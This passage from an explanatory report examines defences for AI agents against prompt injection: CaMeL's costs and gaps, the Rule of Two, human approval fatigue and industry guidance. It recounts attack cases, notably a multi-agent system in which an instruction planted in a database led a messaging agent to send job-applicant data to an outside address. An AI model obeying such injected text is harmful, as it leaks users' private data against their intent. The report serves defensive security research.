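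Nasr and colleagues, who included five of CaMeL's ten designers, left it out of their retest. The low rates above are therefore not evidence that CaMeL would withstand the same attacks, although its design gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the agent.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL needs more computation than an ordinary agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o and found that the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. Researchers also have to run CaMeL live, because it replaces the agent's normal way of working. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a different system from AgentSentry, left CaMeL out of a comparison on a larger set of tasks, partly because of the expense.

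Planning is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. An ordinary agent can look at the screen and decide what to click next, but a planner that never sees the screen must prepare for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks had an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. A model's reading of the situation decided 24 of the 40 branches. Untrusted text can't add a branch to a plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes, so longer plans also give an attacker more choices to influence.

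Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this. Rules that are too strict will make the assistant constantly ask for approval, and rules that are too loose will let attacks through.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee covers the steps an agent may take and, if the rules are right, where data may go, but not whether the data is accurate. If an attacker alters the amount on an invoice, the plan stays the same, so the payment will go through unless a rule compares the amount with a trusted record.

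Some legitimate tasks also depend on instructions in untrusted text, like the emailed code in the *RAISED* example. A planner that writes its program before those instructions arrive, and can't read them, may leave out the steps they require.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists other gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the rules are correct. Information may leak through side channels, and data transfers that the rules allow individually may be harmful in combination.

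CaMeL checks tool calls one at a time while the plan is running. If a company forbids disconnecting a computer from its network without approval, CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a mathematical model and checks every path through it before the agent acts. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can revise the plan. The method simplifies loops to keep the number of cases finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

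Groups of agents create a more serious gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. All three ran GPT-5.2 and were protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database led the messaging agent to send the summary to an outside address too. The coordinator had treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted.

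Nothing else could stop the message because there were no rules for tool calls. A rule about recipients might have stopped it. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate in their benchmark from 0.2% to 0.0%. It made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The small drop in the average success rate understates the fix's effect, because the attack on the messaging agent worked even though such attacks rarely succeeded in the benchmark.

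### The Rule of Two and other design patterns

A simpler way to limit the damage is to restrict what the agent can reach. Meta published one such restriction, the Agents Rule of Two, on 31 October 2025. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the rule means that an agent should never meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft at once. For example, an email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders or by writing only to approved recipients.

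In June 2025, 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft published a set of design patterns for agents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their central trade-off, which is that the patterns deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" in return for better security. One such restriction is keeping the planner away from untrusted data, as CaMeL does.

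The Rule of Two restricts what an agent can access, while a pattern like CaMeL restricts how information moves through the agent. The assistant that emailed Bob reads strangers' messages, has access to a private mailbox and can send mail, so it meets all three conditions. CaMeL allows this but checks each message before it goes out. The Rule of Two would require the company to remove or limit one of the three beforehand. Compliance with the rule is easier to check, often from a list of the agent's tools and permissions, but the rule prevents more of the agent's useful work. Both approaches can lead to the same measure, such as a list of approved recipients.

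Ma and colleagues came closest to an adaptive trial of such restrictions when they tested ten defences. Five of them kept the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini near zero. When the attacks adapted, they began to succeed against four of the five. The exception was Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call and the inputs it may give them. This is encouraging, but Progent relies on someone inspecting the agent's environment and listing which calls are allowed and which are forbidden. That is easier for a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day than for one that sells a general assistant.

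### Human approval

Many agents ask the user before they do something consequential. OpenAI's browser agent is designed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If the model follows an injected instruction, the user can still refuse the action.

The benefit of asking users to approve an agent's actions depends on how often they notice harmful ones. If 3% of attacks get the agent to propose a harmful action and users approve half of those proposals, 1.5% of attacks will succeed. If users approve everything, 3% will succeed. Users who see many harmless requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Tired experts can make mistakes too. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

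Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. A request to send money to a stranger looks suspicious, but a slightly inflated refund to the right customer doesn't. To catch it, the user would have to look up the order, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

The Forum warns that some approval systems may create only "the illusion of oversight", and lists the effect of fatigue among the questions that need research. It cites no measurement of how often people catch a hijacked agent. In a useful trial, people would work with an agent for days while researchers inserted a few attacks among many harmless requests and recorded how many attacks the participants approved and how much time they spent on the requests. A short session in which participants expected an attack would probably overstate how often people catch one.

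Designers can reduce fatigue by requesting approval less often. CaMeL can send a message to a known recipient without approval and request it only for unknown ones. This is harder with groups of agents, because they work in parallel and a person can't review every output.

### What industry guidance recommends

In guidance published in June 2026, the Forum recommends using several defences together. It says developers should train their models to resist injections and add classifiers. Companies that deploy agents should set limits that text in the context can't override, for example on files, network connections and tools. They should give each agent only the access it needs and ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, which is consistent with the results of the retest.

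The guidance cites Meta SecAlign as an example of training, Prompt Guard as an example of detection, and Spotlighting as an example of marking untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues had reported eight months earlier that adaptive attacks beat all three more than 90% of the time, but the Forum's references don't include their paper. A company could follow this part of the guidance and get much less protection than it expected.

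Adaptive trials give some support to training models to rank instructions and to restricting an agent's tools. The Forum cites no trials of the Rule of Two, although Willison's reasoning about data theft supports it. The Forum also suggests, as a direction for research, granting permissions for a single task and revoking them afterwards, but notes that this would be inconvenient for recurring jobs.

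OpenAI's advice to users includes staying logged out of accounts the agent doesn't need and giving it specific instructions. Ma and colleagues found some support for giving specific instructions, since attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. However, they compared different tasks, not the same task worded in two ways, so specific instructions may help less than their results suggest. Giving specific instructions also isn't always possible, because people often use an assistant to avoid reading the document themselves.
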